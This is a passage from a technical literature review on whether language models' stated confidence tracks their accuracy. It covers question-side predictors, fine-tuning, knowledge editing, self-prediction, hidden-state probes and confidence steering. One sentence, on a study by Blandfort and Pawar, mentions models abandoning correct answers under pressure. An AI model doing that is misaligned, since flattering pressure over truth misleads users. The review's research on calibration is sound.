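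The general predictor transferred better to new models than to new questions. After training on MMLU, it ranked TriviaQA answers as well as a predictor trained on TriviaQA, but its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.105, compared with 0.023 for the TriviaQA predictor. Recalibrating it on 5% of the TriviaQA data reduced its ECE to 0.031.

### Clues in the question

A predictor that sees only the question can predict fairly well whether a model will answer it correctly. Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, used a text encoder with 22.7 million parameters, too small to hold many facts. From the wording of the questions, it predicted whether LLaMA-3-8B would answer correctly with an AUROC between 0.67 and 0.83 on six datasets. Some of the clues are crude, such as whether a question has only two options, since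 guessing gets half of those right, or which subject it covers, since a model may be strong in one subject and weak in another.

On ParaRel, a set of simple factual questions, the encoder scored 0.826 and a probe that read LLaMA's hidden states scored 0.888. When Seo and colleagues tested on subjects absent from the training data, the encoder's score fell to 0.576 and the probe's to 0.703. The encoder's margin above chance was 84% of the probe's in the original test but only 37% on new subjects. The probe's remaining advantage isn't necessarily due to self-knowledge, because LLaMA's hidden states may represent a question's difficulty better than a tiny encoder can.

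Seo and colleagues also tested a measure taken directly from the model's output, by prompting LLaMA to answer in one word and using the probabilities of its first answer token. This measure scored 0.692 on the original ParaRel, well below the probe, but 0.731 on new subjects, where it beat the probe. The result resembles that of Yax and colleagues, in whose experiments the signal tied to the model's own answer distribution also transferred better than what the model had learned about particular topics.

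A sense of difficulty that many models share could explain much of this. In *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, Moran and Whiting (2026) asked 20 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to predict whether they could solve each question before trying it. The study gave the models no special confidence training. On general-knowledge questions, a single shared factor accounted for about 55% of the variation in their confidence, and the models differed mainly in how readily they answered yes.

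Moran and Whiting then compared the models in pairs. If one model predicts that it can answer a question and the other predicts that it can't, the first should do better on that question. On general knowledge, the rank correlation between the difference in confidence and the difference in performance was only 0.037, and it disappeared among pairs with similar overall accuracy. They also sampled one model's judgement 20 times and compared it with the average of all the models' single judgements. The average was better at predicting that model's correctness in six of seven cases. For Claude 3 Haiku on general knowledge, the AUROC was 0.750 for the average and 0.622 for Haiku's own judgement. Averaging over many models cancels noise, so the average could predict better even if the models had some self-knowledge. The pairwise result is harder to reconcile with self-knowledge.

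Moran and Whiting noticed that reasoning models were solving one set of maths problems before stating their confidence, which explained why those problems had seemed to be an exception. They consider this a workaround because they were looking for models that could judge their ability to solve a problem without attempting it. But it would be useful for a student with out-of-date labels, because attempting the problem draws on the student's current abilities.

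### Questions on which models differ

If another model predicts a model's errors as well as the model itself does, the model's good confidence doesn't prove that it reads its own state, but doesn't rule this out either. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) reports that its models were either both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions. A model that knew exactly which questions it could answer, and nothing about the other model, could therefore predict the other's result correctly about 80% of the time by assuming the two results match.

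Ashuach and colleagues trained probes to predict whether Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B would answer a question correctly. Some probes read the model's own hidden states and others read those of a different model. On the full test sets, using a model's own states gave no consistent advantage. They then tested the same probes only on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On these questions, the model's own states gave significantly better predictions in all nine combinations of model and factual dataset, closing about 5% of the gap between the AUROC from the other model's states and a perfect score. In maths there was still no advantage, perhaps because any model's hidden states reflect how hard a calculation is. That would fit the study by Yax and colleagues, in which confidence on sums followed a learned record of accuracy.

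The factual advantage is real but very small. The differences that Ashuach and colleagues report imply that probes of a model's own states averaged an AUROC of only about 0.50 to 0.57 on these questions, which is close to guessing. The choice of questions also puts probes of the other model's states at a disadvantage. Only one of the two models answered each question correctly, so any information the other model's states contain about its own success misleads a probe predicting the first model's success. This disadvantage can arise only if hidden states hold something specific to one model, so the result is still evidence that a model has a little private knowledge. Kadavath and colleagues found a similarly small effect four years earlier, also on questions where two models differed.

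Results on other kinds of self-prediction are also mixed. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Binder and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations, and it did so more accurately than a second model trained on the first one's behaviour. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) used the same design to test whether models could predict how their behaviour would change under altered conditions, and found that Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B predicted each other as well as themselves. In contrast, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that a model's explanations of its own answers helped other models predict its behaviour, and helped more than explanations from different models that had given the same answer, even when those models were stronger.

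Some apparent self-knowledge has a simpler explanation. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) discusses a model that seemed able to report its own sampling temperature. But when the prompt asked for a "crazy" sentence, the model generally reported a high temperature whatever the actual setting, so it was judging the style of the text, which any reader could do. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) examined tasks in which models predict labels derived from their own hidden states. Probes given only the input features, before the network had processed them, did as well as the models or better.

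The distinction matters for old labels because a question looks the same before and after one model's knowledge changes, so a shared sense of difficulty can't reflect the change. Only the model-specific part of the signal can, and on factual questions that part is small when the model has to judge before it answers. A student that answers or reasons first can also use its own attempt. Changing what a model knows tests more directly which signal it uses. Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) did this in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* by teaching a model invented facts.

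## Does stated confidence follow when the model's knowledge changes?

To see whether a model's sense of what it knows keeps up with its knowledge, Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models*, fine-tuned seven models on questions from TriviaQA. Before and after, they asked each model whether it could correctly answer a set of other TriviaQA questions. They scored its judgment by the probability of "yes" relative to "no":

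J = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no)).

They then had the model answer the questions and used AUROC to compare J with the results. Nobody had trained the model to make these judgments before the update, so the experiment involves no old labels and tests the model's default sense of what it knows.

| Model | Accuracy before → after | AUROC before | AUROC after | AUROC if the ranking had stayed the same | AUROC after judgment training |
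|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 20% → 22% | 0.519 | 0.503 | 0.52 | 0.730 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 35% → 41% | 0.529 | 0.494 | 0.52 | 0.777 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 39% → 51% | 0.739 | 0.519 | 0.68 | 0.790 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53% → 60% | 0.724 | 0.682 | 0.70 | 0.824 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 66% → 72% | 0.762 | 0.766 | 0.74 | 0.830 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68% → 72% | 0.819 | 0.793 | 0.80 | 0.839 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 74% → 76% | 0.672 | 0.634 | 0.67 | 0.735 |

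Accuracy rose in every model and AUROC fell in six of the seven, although it had little room to fall in the two smallest. Since the test questions were not in the training data, the accuracy gains probably come from facts becoming easier to retrieve or from tidier answers.

The fifth column is a calculation from the other figures. It assumes that the model's judgments kept their old order, that it forgot nothing, and that its new right answers were a random selection of the questions it used to get wrong. The expected AUROC is then

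0.5 + (old AUROC − 0.5) · (old accuracy / new accuracy).

The results for the 7B and 32B models are close to what Fu and colleagues measured, so these models may have ranked the questions much as before while their knowledge changed. The 3B model fell far below this level, and the old ranking would have predicted its new answers better than its actual judgments did. Most of the other differences are too small to interpret, because an AUROC measured on about 1,000 questions has a standard error of roughly 0.016.

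AUROC does not measure how often a model answers "yes". In the next table, a false claim is a "yes" on a question the model gets wrong, and a false denial is a "no" on one it gets right. The last column is calculated from the error rates and the accuracies.

| Model | False claims, share of wrong answers | False denials, share of right answers | Said yes, all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 28% → 1% | 85% → 98% | 25% → 1% |
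| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 56% → 62% | 38% → 36% | 58% → 63% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 8% → 18% | 68% → 86% | 17% → 16% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 51% → 36% | 20% → 39% | 66% → 51% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 50% → 59% | 19% → 15% | 70% → 78% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 62% → 73% | 8% → 8% | 82% → 87% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 81% → 70% | 16% → 25% | 83% → 74% |

After the update, Qwen2.5-7B got more questions right but answered yes less often when asked whether it knew the answer. The 14B and 32B models answered yes more often, by about as many percentage points as their accuracy rose, so their stated confidence kept up on average. But they also answered yes for a larger share of the questions they still got wrong.

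Training the judgment after the update raised AUROC above its original level in all seven models, but the judgment had not been trained before. Two older models, LLaMA-2-7B and 13B, stayed at chance even after this training.

Fu and colleagues suggest that a model recalls a fact and judges whether it knows that fact in different parts of the network. When they corrupted a question and restored the hidden states layer by layer, the judgment recovered best about two thirds of the way through the network, whereas earlier work had placed factual recall at about one third. Fine-tuning on facts also mostly changed the early and middle layers. This separation could explain why the judgment would stay the same after fine-tuning, but not why it would lose nearly all its information.

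### A heavier update

In their main experiment, Fu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B for five passes over 5,000 questions. Its accuracy rose from 68.0% to 87.4% on these questions and fell from 67.2% to 54.6% on 1,000 others. When judging its confidence, the trained model answered yes to almost everything, although it should have become more confident on the trained questions and less confident on the others. AUROC fell from 0.702 to 0.458 on the trained questions and from 0.688 to 0.519 on the others.

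The size of the collapse depends on the details of training. In three further runs with a larger batch size, accuracy on the held-out questions fell slightly more, but the average AUROC was 0.627, about what an unchanged ranking would give.

Sampling the updated model again would not have helped much. In the main run, agreement among new samples had an AUROC of 0.567 on the held-out questions, and semantic entropy had 0.526. The AUROC of answer probability fell from 0.730 on the original model to 0.541. So the update had made the uncertainty in the model's answers a worse guide to correctness, as well as damaging its judgment. Even a student that tracked the updated model's uncertainty perfectly would have given poor confidence estimates.

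### A judgment trained before the update

A student trained on old labels learns to state its confidence before its knowledge changes. Fu and colleagues tested a similar case by training a small adapter to make the confidence judgment, freezing it, and then teaching the model two more batches of trivia. The adapter's labels recorded whether the model had answered correctly at several points during the first update.

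| After update | Held-out accuracy | AUROC of the frozen judgment | False claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65.9% | 0.798 | 45.5% |
| 2 | 64.4% | 0.776 | 68.8% |
| 3 | 66.1% | 0.754 | 75.2% |

The ranking held up fairly well, losing about 15% of its margin above chance. But by the end the model labeled as "known" three quarters of the questions it got wrong, though its accuracy on the held-out questions had hardly changed. In this, the model resembles the hypothetical student from the first section that becomes more confident everywhere. An adapter retrained after each update kept its AUROC at about 0.80 and reduced false "known" labels to about 20%.

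The reported AUROCs cover only held-out questions, which leaves out the questions where the model's knowledge changed most. The third update, for instance, raised accuracy on its own batch from 63% to 94%, so saying yes more often on those questions would usually have been right. The AUROCs therefore can't show whether the frozen judgment followed the new facts.

False claims may have become so common because the trained judgment partly measures how consistently the model gives an answer. Fu and colleagues collected 1,149 questions on which all 16 of the model's samples were wrong. The average J was 0.41 where the wrong answers were scattered and 0.81 where they nearly all agreed, although the second group had only 31 questions. Fine-tuning often makes answers more uniform, which would raise such a judgment even without a gain in accuracy.

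Familiar wording may also affect stated confidence. Average J was 0.67 when a few related words came before the question and 0.18 when the words were unrelated, while accuracy differed by only 5 points. Repeated training on trivia could make trivia questions in general seem familiar. Either explanation would fit the results, but both need a direct test, such as sampling the model after every update.

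The same study also tested EliCal, a published adapter that is closer to distilled sample agreement. According to its developers, EliCal learns first to reproduce sample agreement and then to match a small number of graded answers. On the original Qwen2.5-7B, Fu and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.810 for EliCal's confidence on held-out questions. After the heavy update to the model, the AUROC was 0.644, a loss of about half its margin above chance.

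The adapter also changed the model's answers, so that result doesn't clearly show confidence failing to keep up. On the questions used for the update, accuracy was 87.4% without EliCal and 64.8% with it, so loading the adapter undid most of what the model had just learned. The two sets of weight changes may have interfered with each other.

### Old and new answers accepted together

One can also propose an answer to a model and ask whether that answer is right. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) did this in *The Future of Facts* with 150 invented facts, such as that a drug called Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease. They taught the facts to eight open-weight models through ten paraphrased sentences per fact. Once a model had learned a fact, they put a new answer into all ten sentences and continued training. The training never included the test questions.

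The models switched to the new answer and almost stopped producing the old one. But they still answered yes when asked whether the old answer was correct, as they did for the new one. Davidson and colleagues find this unsurprising, since the new sentences never state that the old fact is false.

The effect on stated confidence depends on which answer the model is rating. A student that gives the new answer with high confidence would look up to date, and the leftover belief would appear only if somebody asked about the old answer. The two incompatible answers might then each get 90% confidence. Sample agreement can't be 90% for both, because the shares of different answers add up to at most one. Davidson and colleagues recorded yes or no rather than probabilities, so their results don't show how strong the leftover belief is.

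They also found that models learned to recognize a fact before they could produce it, and that training on unrelated facts damaged recognition less than production. If a student's confidence before answering draws on recognition, it should rise too early when the model learns a fact and fall too late when the model forgets it, leaving the model overconfident in both cases. This is a guess based on the order in which the two abilities change, since the study did not measure stated confidence.

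Large commercial models may also retain traces of earlier knowledge. When asked whether a song held a given Billboard chart position in a particular week, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 rejected random top-ten songs more reliably than songs that had held that position a week earlier or later. This is weaker evidence than the experiment with invented facts, because the models could simply be confusing neighbouring weeks.

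### Confidence after knowledge editing

Knowledge editing replaces single facts in a model without ordinary retraining, often by changing a small part of the weights. In *Knowledge Editing Induces Underconfidence in Language Models*, Hasegawa, Sakai and colleagues (2025) edited ten models in three ways. One edit, for example, was meant to make a model give Syria as Leonardo DiCaprio's country of citizenship. They measured confidence as the probability of the answer's tokens and compared average confidence with accuracy.

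The next table covers the five models without instruction tuning, edited with the ROME method and tested on reworded prompts. "Before" refers to the old answer and "after" to the new one. Average confidence is accuracy plus the signed calibration gap that Hasegawa and colleagues report.

| Model | Accuracy before → after | Average confidence before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 18% → 53% | 15% → 43% |
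| Qwen2.5-7B | 0% → 67% | 8% → 53% |
| Llama3-8B | 25% → 69% | 13% → 55% |
| Llama3.2-3B | 13% → 67% | 9% → 52% |
| Mistral-7B | 18% → 38% | 16% → 36% |

The edited models were underconfident by 2 to 16 percentage points, which supports the paper's title. But confidence still followed most of the change in accuracy, rising 67% to 97% as much. Llama3-8B was already almost as underconfident before the edit. Qwen's accuracy of zero before editing is more likely due to answer format than to missing knowledge. Hasegawa and colleagues suggest that an edit counts as successful once the new answer is clearly the most likely, so nothing raises its probability further to match accuracy.

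In the instruction-tuned versions, this shift often offset the overconfidence that such models tend to have. Similarly, *Diagnosing Hidden Instabilities in Model Editing via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) reports that several kinds of edit consistently increased uncertainty when the prompts were varied.

An answer's token probability is the chance of sampling exactly that string, so it is closer to sample agreement than to stated confidence. The results show that agreement would move after an edit, but not that the model's stated confidence would move with it. Fu and colleagues tested yes-or-no judgments after an edit of 200 facts, and AUROC on those facts fell from 0.594 to 0.553. But the model knew only seven of the facts (3.5%) before the edit, far too few for the pre-edit AUROC to be reliable.

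Editing can also disturb confidence on facts that nobody edited. Anand (2026), in *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, made 1,000 edits to Qwen2.5-7B and tested it on 174 other facts. The model had known all of these facts before the edits. At the test it also saw a passage that supported or contradicted its remembered answer, and Anand computed

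M = ln P(alternative answer) − ln P(remembered answer).

The further M is from zero, the more confident the model is in its choice between the two answers. Anand sorted the choices by this confidence and computed the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), which averages the error rate as less confident choices are progressively included. A lower AURC is better. As a control, Anand made random changes of the same size to the weights in the same layers.

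| Change to the model | MMLU accuracy | Perplexity | Rise in AURC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.75% | 9.8 | 0 |
| Random changes of matched size | 62.50% | 9.9 | 0.005 |
| 1,000 edits by gentle fine-tuning | 62.75% | 29.0 | 0.107 |
| 1,000 edits with MEMIT | 60.50% | 11.5 | 0.102 |
| Much larger random changes | 37.25% | 26.0 | 0.088 |

Gentle fine-tuning didn't change MMLU accuracy, but it harmed the ranking about twenty times as much as the matched random changes did. Anand concludes that the harm isn't a loss of general ability. The perplexity results make this less certain for fine-tuning. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, and random changes that raised it almost as much as fine-tuning did caused about four fifths as much harm. The evidence is clearer for MEMIT, a method that edits many facts at once, because it raised perplexity only slightly.

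The model's ECE on MMLU was about 0.30 before and after both kinds of edit, so an ordinary calibration test would have missed the problem. Anand's measure concerns whether to believe a document, which is quite different from stating confidence in an answer. Still, the result means developers can't assume that an edit leaves confidence unchanged on every question whose answer stayed the same.

### Self-predictions that did follow

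The best evidence that a learned self-report can follow a change in the model comes from Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*. They trained GPT-4o on 30,000 examples to predict simple properties of its own answers, such as their second letter. They then fine-tuned it on 1,000 answers written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which also changed how it answered other prompts. The second round of training included no questions about the model's own behaviour.

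Suppose the model used to continue a list of countries with Somalia and now continues it with China. The correct prediction for the second letter of its answer has changed from "o" to "h". On new prompts where the model's answer had changed, the model predicted its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7%. GPT-4 gave similar results and GPT-3.5 weaker ones.

The predictions therefore changed only partly with the model, since at least 43% of them matched neither behaviour. Binder and colleagues propose that the model simulates its answer internally and then extracts the property from it. This would explain why the model failed to predict features of long outputs, such as the main character of a story. It would also explain why predictions change when the model does, because the simulation would use the model's current weights.

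A student could estimate its confidence in the same way, by working out how strongly it favours its answer. One of Binder and colleagues' results suggests this is possible. They trained Llama 3.1 70B only on its most likely answers, but its predictions came to reflect how its answers varied over 20 samples. On a task of continuing lists of animals, the average difference between predicted and actual frequencies fell from 23.0 to 8.7 points. When one model learned to predict another model's behaviour instead, the difference fell only to 21.3. Llama improved less on other properties.

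This supports the idea that stated confidence follows how much the model's samples currently agree. It is weaker evidence that confidence follows accuracy, because a model can compute the second letter of its answer but, as Binder and colleagues note, has no direct access to whether the answer is true.

Several later papers dispute what the experiment shows about introspection. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) argues for controlling for the similarity between models, since a model could predict itself better than it predicts others just because it is most similar to itself. With that control, it found no sign of introspection about language. *Would this change your answer?*, discussed in the previous section, also found no advantage for self-prediction. These objections are strongest against Binder and colleagues' comparisons between different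 models. They matter less for the test with changed behaviour, because it checks whether a model's predictions match its new behaviour or its own old behaviour.

*Can LLMs Introspect?* accepts that the model uses information about itself but distinguishes simulating an answer from monitoring one's own states. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly distinguishes modelling oneself from being aware of one's own processing. This distinction matters little for out-of-date labels, since a simulation that runs on current weights would be good enough.

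A simpler mechanism might produce the same result. In *Me, Myself, and π* (2026), Qwen3-8B learned to begin its answers to 500 prompts with arbitrary words from a list of 50. It then became better at answering "What will my first word likely be?" without training on such questions. According to the paper, the model associates each prompt with its new word and gives that word when asked about itself. Such an association keeps the model's reports about its answer up to date, but it needn't include information about how often the model would give that answer.

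According to *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Plunkett and colleagues (2025) found another case of self-reports that reflect new training. They trained models to make choices using random importance weights, and the models then reported those weights accurately. The reports may come from stored knowledge about the trained behaviour. That would again be enough for them to reflect one change, but they might not stay accurate after the next.

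Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, are more pessimistic. They asked 12 models how often they would do things like abandon a correct answer under pressure. Even when the models saw the exact test items, their predictions correlated only 0.24 with their behaviour, while their predictions about "capable AI agents in general" correlated 0.28 with it. Fine-tuning a model on records of its own behaviour improved some predictions, but it also changed the behaviour, so the predictions partly described how the model had behaved before tuning. Confidence training can cause the same mismatch by changing a model's accuracy, which fell in Cacioli's repaired model.

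### The missing experiment

The most direct test would be to train a student on sample agreement, change its knowledge through SFT or RLVR, and then compare its stated confidence with both the old and new agreement. No published study appears to have done all of this. Hager et al. and Cacioli stop after confidence training, and Yax et al. found their consistency signal in a model whose answers never changed.

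*Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026) comes closest in design. It trains confidence adapters on earlier checkpoints of a model, tests them on later ones, and compares them with an adapter trained on the later checkpoints. Because an adapter trained on a single checkpoint may pick up features specific to that checkpoint, the paper also trains adapters on several checkpoints together. It uses sample agreement as a competing measure of confidence. However, these are checkpoints of pretrained models, and a model's answers may change differently under instruction tuning or a correctness reward.

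The other studies each supply part of the experiment.

| Study | What it measured | Trained before the change? | Change to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fu and colleagues, seven models | Yes or no before answering | No | SFT on trivia |
| Fu and colleagues, frozen adapter | Yes or no before answering | Yes, on right and wrong answers | More SFT on trivia |
| Fu and colleagues, EliCal | Confidence from an adapter | Yes, on agreement and then graded answers | SFT on trivia |
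| Davidson and colleagues | Yes or no to a proposed answer | No | SFT on replaced facts |
| Hasegawa and colleagues | Token probability | No | Editing |
| Anand | Log odds of two answers | No | Editing |
| Binder and colleagues | Predicted properties of answers | Yes, on the model's own answers | SFT on another model's answers |

The EliCal comparison has nearly the right sequence of steps, but it scores confidence only against whether answers are correct. A low AUROC there could mean that confidence still matches the old agreement or no longer matches anything. The seven-model experiment has the same ambiguity, so the unchanged-ranking calculation is useful, though only as indirect evidence. Settling this requires the old and new agreement for each question, especially where the two differ.

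None of these experiments uses RLVR to change what the model knows. RLVR can make answers more uniform as well as more accurate, and the SFT results don't show whether a student's stated confidence would be less accurate after RLVR if it followed the current agreement among its samples or if it repeated its old labels.

The timing of the judgment may also matter. Fu and colleagues asked for it before the answer, whereas the students in Hager and colleagues' and Cacioli's work state their confidence afterwards. On 440 maths problems, Fu and colleagues' trained judgment had an AUROC of 0.60 when based on the question alone and 0.91 when based on the model's full reasoning. Students that rate a finished attempt may therefore follow changes in their knowledge better than these experiments suggest.

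## Do models hold uncertainty information that they do not state?

A model whose stated confidence is out of date might still have a better estimate in its hidden states. Cacioli cites experiments in which linear probes predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.6 to 0.8 on questions where stated confidence predicted it at close to chance. Cacioli calls this a readout failure, meaning that the signal exists but doesn't reach the text.

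To train such a probe, researchers run a model on many questions and record the hidden state h at one position in one layer. They then look for weights w and a constant b that bring

ŷ = w · h + b

close to a label y, for instance the share of right answers among 50 samples. A hidden state has thousands of entries, so with only a few thousand questions the weights can easily fit noise. Ridge regression limits this by minimising

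Σ (y − ŷ)² + λ‖w‖²,

where a larger λ forces the weights to be smaller. Researchers usually choose λ and the layer on a second set of questions and report the score on a third.

A probe's high score shows that a weighted sum of the hidden state can extract the information, but not that the model uses it. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, for example, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) found that probes could predict Gemma 3 27B's stated confidence from several tokens in the prompt, even though changing the hidden state at those tokens had no effect on the confidence it stated.

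A probe can also score well just by recognising the type of question, as Seo and colleagues' text encoder did. Suppose a model gets 90% of questions about capitals right and 20% of questions about battles, and a test has equal numbers of each. A probe that detects only the subject would have an AUROC of 0.85, even though it would give every question about capitals the same score.

### Separate directions for accuracy and confidence

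In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) fitted two probes to the base version of Qwen2.5-7B. The first was trained to predict the model's empirical accuracy over 50 samples from the hidden state at the end of a prompt that asked for an answer but didn't mention confidence. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.80 with binned accuracy. On held-out questions, it explained at most 55% of the variation in accuracy, which is still a lot given that prompt.

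The second probe predicted the number the model wrote when asked only to rate its confidence, and explained up to 85% of the variation in that number. Miao and Ungar then compared the two probes' weight vectors by their cosine, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular directions and −1 for opposite ones. The cosine was below 0.04 in every layer. They conclude that the model contains a good estimate of its accuracy but that its stated confidence is based on something else.

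Two probes with perpendicular weights can still have correlated outputs, because the entries of a hidden state can vary together. The covariance of the outputs is w₁ᵀ Σ_h w₂, where Σ_h is the covariance matrix of the hidden states, and it can be large even when w₁ · w₂ is zero. Miao and Ungar therefore found ten directions for each quantity and deleted them. Deleting the accuracy directions left 96–99% of the confidence probe's explained variation intact, while deleting the confidence directions left 72–96% of the accuracy probe's. The best-matched combinations of directions had a correlation of 0.23 to 0.36 in most layers. So the two signals are mostly but not completely separate.

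The result also depends on how one defines a direction. Miao and Ungar also computed a confidence direction by subtracting the average hidden state for low confidence from the average for high confidence, and they computed an accuracy direction the same way. When the prompt asked only for a confidence rating, the cosine between the two directions reached +0.26, a modest alignment. When the prompt asked for both a rating and a solution, the cosine was negative in every layer and fell to −0.63, so the direction for higher stated confidence pointed away from the direction for higher accuracy.

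Miao and Ungar call this "reasoning contamination" and suggest that the model mistakes effort for competence. The name is doubtful, because their joint prompt asks for the rating first and they read the hidden states before the model has written anything. The effect seems to come from the request to do both tasks rather than from written reasoning. It may not apply to the student models trained by Hager and colleagues or by Cacioli, which state their confidence after answering.

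### Steering confidence up and down

To test whether the confidence direction affects what the model writes, Miao and Ungar changed the hidden states directly. They first asked each question with 11 different notes about confidence, one of which told the model to assume it was likely to be wrong. For each question, they took the average hidden state when the model stated more than 75% confidence and subtracted the average when it stated less than 25%. The mean of these differences is the steering vector v. During generation they replaced h with

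h + α · v̂,

where v̂ is v rescaled to the typical length of a hidden state. The table gives average stated confidence in percent. The base models were rating themselves on competition problems from MATH. For the instruction-tuned models, Miao and Ungar used the vector from the corresponding base model.

| Model family | Base, α = −0.75 | Base, α = 0 | Base, α = +0.75 | Tuned, α = −0.75 | Tuned, α = 0 | Tuned, α = +0.75 |
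|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 23.1 | 64.7 | 99.0 | 37.6 | 63.2 | 90.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.2 | 45.3 | 85.8 | 11.4 | 87.8 | 95.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29.3 | 66.0 | 92.5 | 38.6 | 88.4 | 98.6 |

A vector made from MATH also worked on other subjects, though unevenly. On TriviaQA it moved Llama's average confidence between 6% and 77%, but Qwen's only between 53% and 64%.

The direction that controls stated confidence therefore survives instruction tuning in a usable form. Miao and Ungar infer that tuned models may be overconfident because their stated confidence does not draw on a signal they still contain. But the steering vector contrasts high and low confidence on the same question, so it captures how confidently the model speaks rather than how likely it is to be right. Its transfer does not show whether the accuracy direction also survives. Testing that would require applying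 the base model's accuracy probe to the tuned model's hidden states.

They also combined the two findings by using the accuracy probe to set a target for each question, then steering the model until its stated confidence matched. The average gap between stated confidence and empirical accuracy on MATH fell from 36.9 to 11.8 points for Qwen and from 20.2 to 10.5 for Llama. This is a large improvement, although the comparison doesn't include a model that always states its average accuracy, which can do well on a hard test. The method also relies entirely on the probe, so if the probe is out of date, the model's stated confidence will be too.

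### Using an old probe on a fine-tuned model

Suppose a developer keeps a linear probe's weights w fixed and trains the model further. If training changes the hidden state for a question by Δ, the probe's output changes by w · Δ. Ideally, this equals the change in the model's accuracy on that question. The output should rise by 0.4 if accuracy rose from 0.5 to 0.9, and stay the same if accuracy did not change.

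Training might instead shift all hidden states by a similar amount. The probe would then rank questions as before but overestimate or underestimate the model's accuracy on all of them, which a few graded answers could correct. Or training might store the accuracy information along a different direction, where the old probe would miss it but a new one could still find it. So when an old probe fails, it is worth fitting a new one before concluding that the model has lost the information.

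The frozen adapter of Fu and colleagues seems to fit the case of a general shift best, because its ranking held up fairly well while its false claims increased. The comparison is loose, since the adapter was a trained part of the network and not a linear probe. Miao and Ungar's steering result gives some reason for optimism, because one direction kept its meaning through instruction tuning and others may too. Training a probe on several checkpoints at once, as *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* does with its adapters, should favour directions that stay stable.

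### Where a model computes its stated confidence

Kumaran and colleagues asked whether Gemma 3 27B computes its confidence from the question and answer only when a rating is requested, or computes it as soon as it finishes answering and retrieves the result later. After the model answered a trivia question, the prompt continued with a new line and then a request for a confidence rating.

Steering the hidden state at the newline changed the rating, most strongly in layers 21 to 25. Steering at the last token of the prompt, just before the rating, also changed it, but in later layers (30 to 35). Steering at the token right after the newline had no effect. Copying the newline's hidden state from a question with high confidence into one with low confidence raised the rating, although the question and answer in the prompt were unchanged.

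In another test, Kumaran and colleagues stopped the last token from attending to earlier ones. Blocking its attention to the newline changed about 21% of ratings, while blocking its attention to the question and answer changed about 10%, no more than a control did. With a longer prompt, blocking attention to the newline had no effect, which they attribute to other tokens passing the information along. Overall, the tests support the second account, in which the model evaluates its answer right away and stores the result.

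The stored evaluation draws on more than the probabilities of the answer's tokens. Six measures based on token probabilities together explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, whereas the hidden state at the newline explained 38%. Kumaran and colleagues describe this as a sophisticated self-evaluation. But stated confidence was worse than average token probability at separating correct answers from incorrect ones (AUROC 0.71 versus 0.75).

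These findings suggest how stated confidence could stay up to date as a model learns. The state at the newline depends on the model's current weights and the answer it has just given, so new knowledge can affect the rating. But Gemma was not trained on confidence labels, and such training might teach a student to rate the question and ignore the answer. One of the tests could detect this. When Kumaran and colleagues replaced the answer's tokens with uninformative averages, Gemma's confidence fell from high to the lowest category, whereas a student that rates only the question would stay confident.

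### Deciding whether to answer

If models hold uncertainty that they don't state, it might show up in what they do. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, gave four models 1,000 factual questions with four options, then asked the same questions again with a fifth option to abstain. Stated confidence from the first round predicted which questions each model would skip in the second, even after adjusting for the probability of the chosen option and the question's difficulty and wording. This is surprising because stated confidence predicted correctness less well than that probability did. The two measures correlated at only 0.3 to 0.4, so each contains information the other lacks.

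They also steered Gemma 3 27B along a confidence direction, and its abstention rate ranged from 66.5% at one extreme of steering to 7.0% at the other. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the direction partly encodes the tendency to abstain. They built it from the difference between questions where the model strongly preferred answering over abstaining and questions where that preference was weak. Steering along it would therefore change the abstention rate even if the model had no separate sense of confidence.

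In the same study, Gemma's hidden state just before it chose an option contained plenty of information about its confidence, but hardly any about whether it was right beyond what the option probability already provided. A probe of that state explained 39% of the variation in stated confidence and 58% of the variation in option probability. It predicted correctness with an AUROC of only 0.59, slightly below the 0.62 for option probability itself. This limits how much hidden knowledge of correctness one can expect before an answer.

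### Hedging and sample disagreement

Models also express uncertainty in words, as in "maybe Bournemouth". Ji, Yu and colleagues had a second model score how much each answer hedged and compared the scores with semantic entropy in *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations* (2025). The correlation, averaged over three sets of factual questions, was about 0.3 for three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and 0.60 for Llama-3.1-70B. Without special training, the smaller models' wording only weakly reflects how much their samples disagree.

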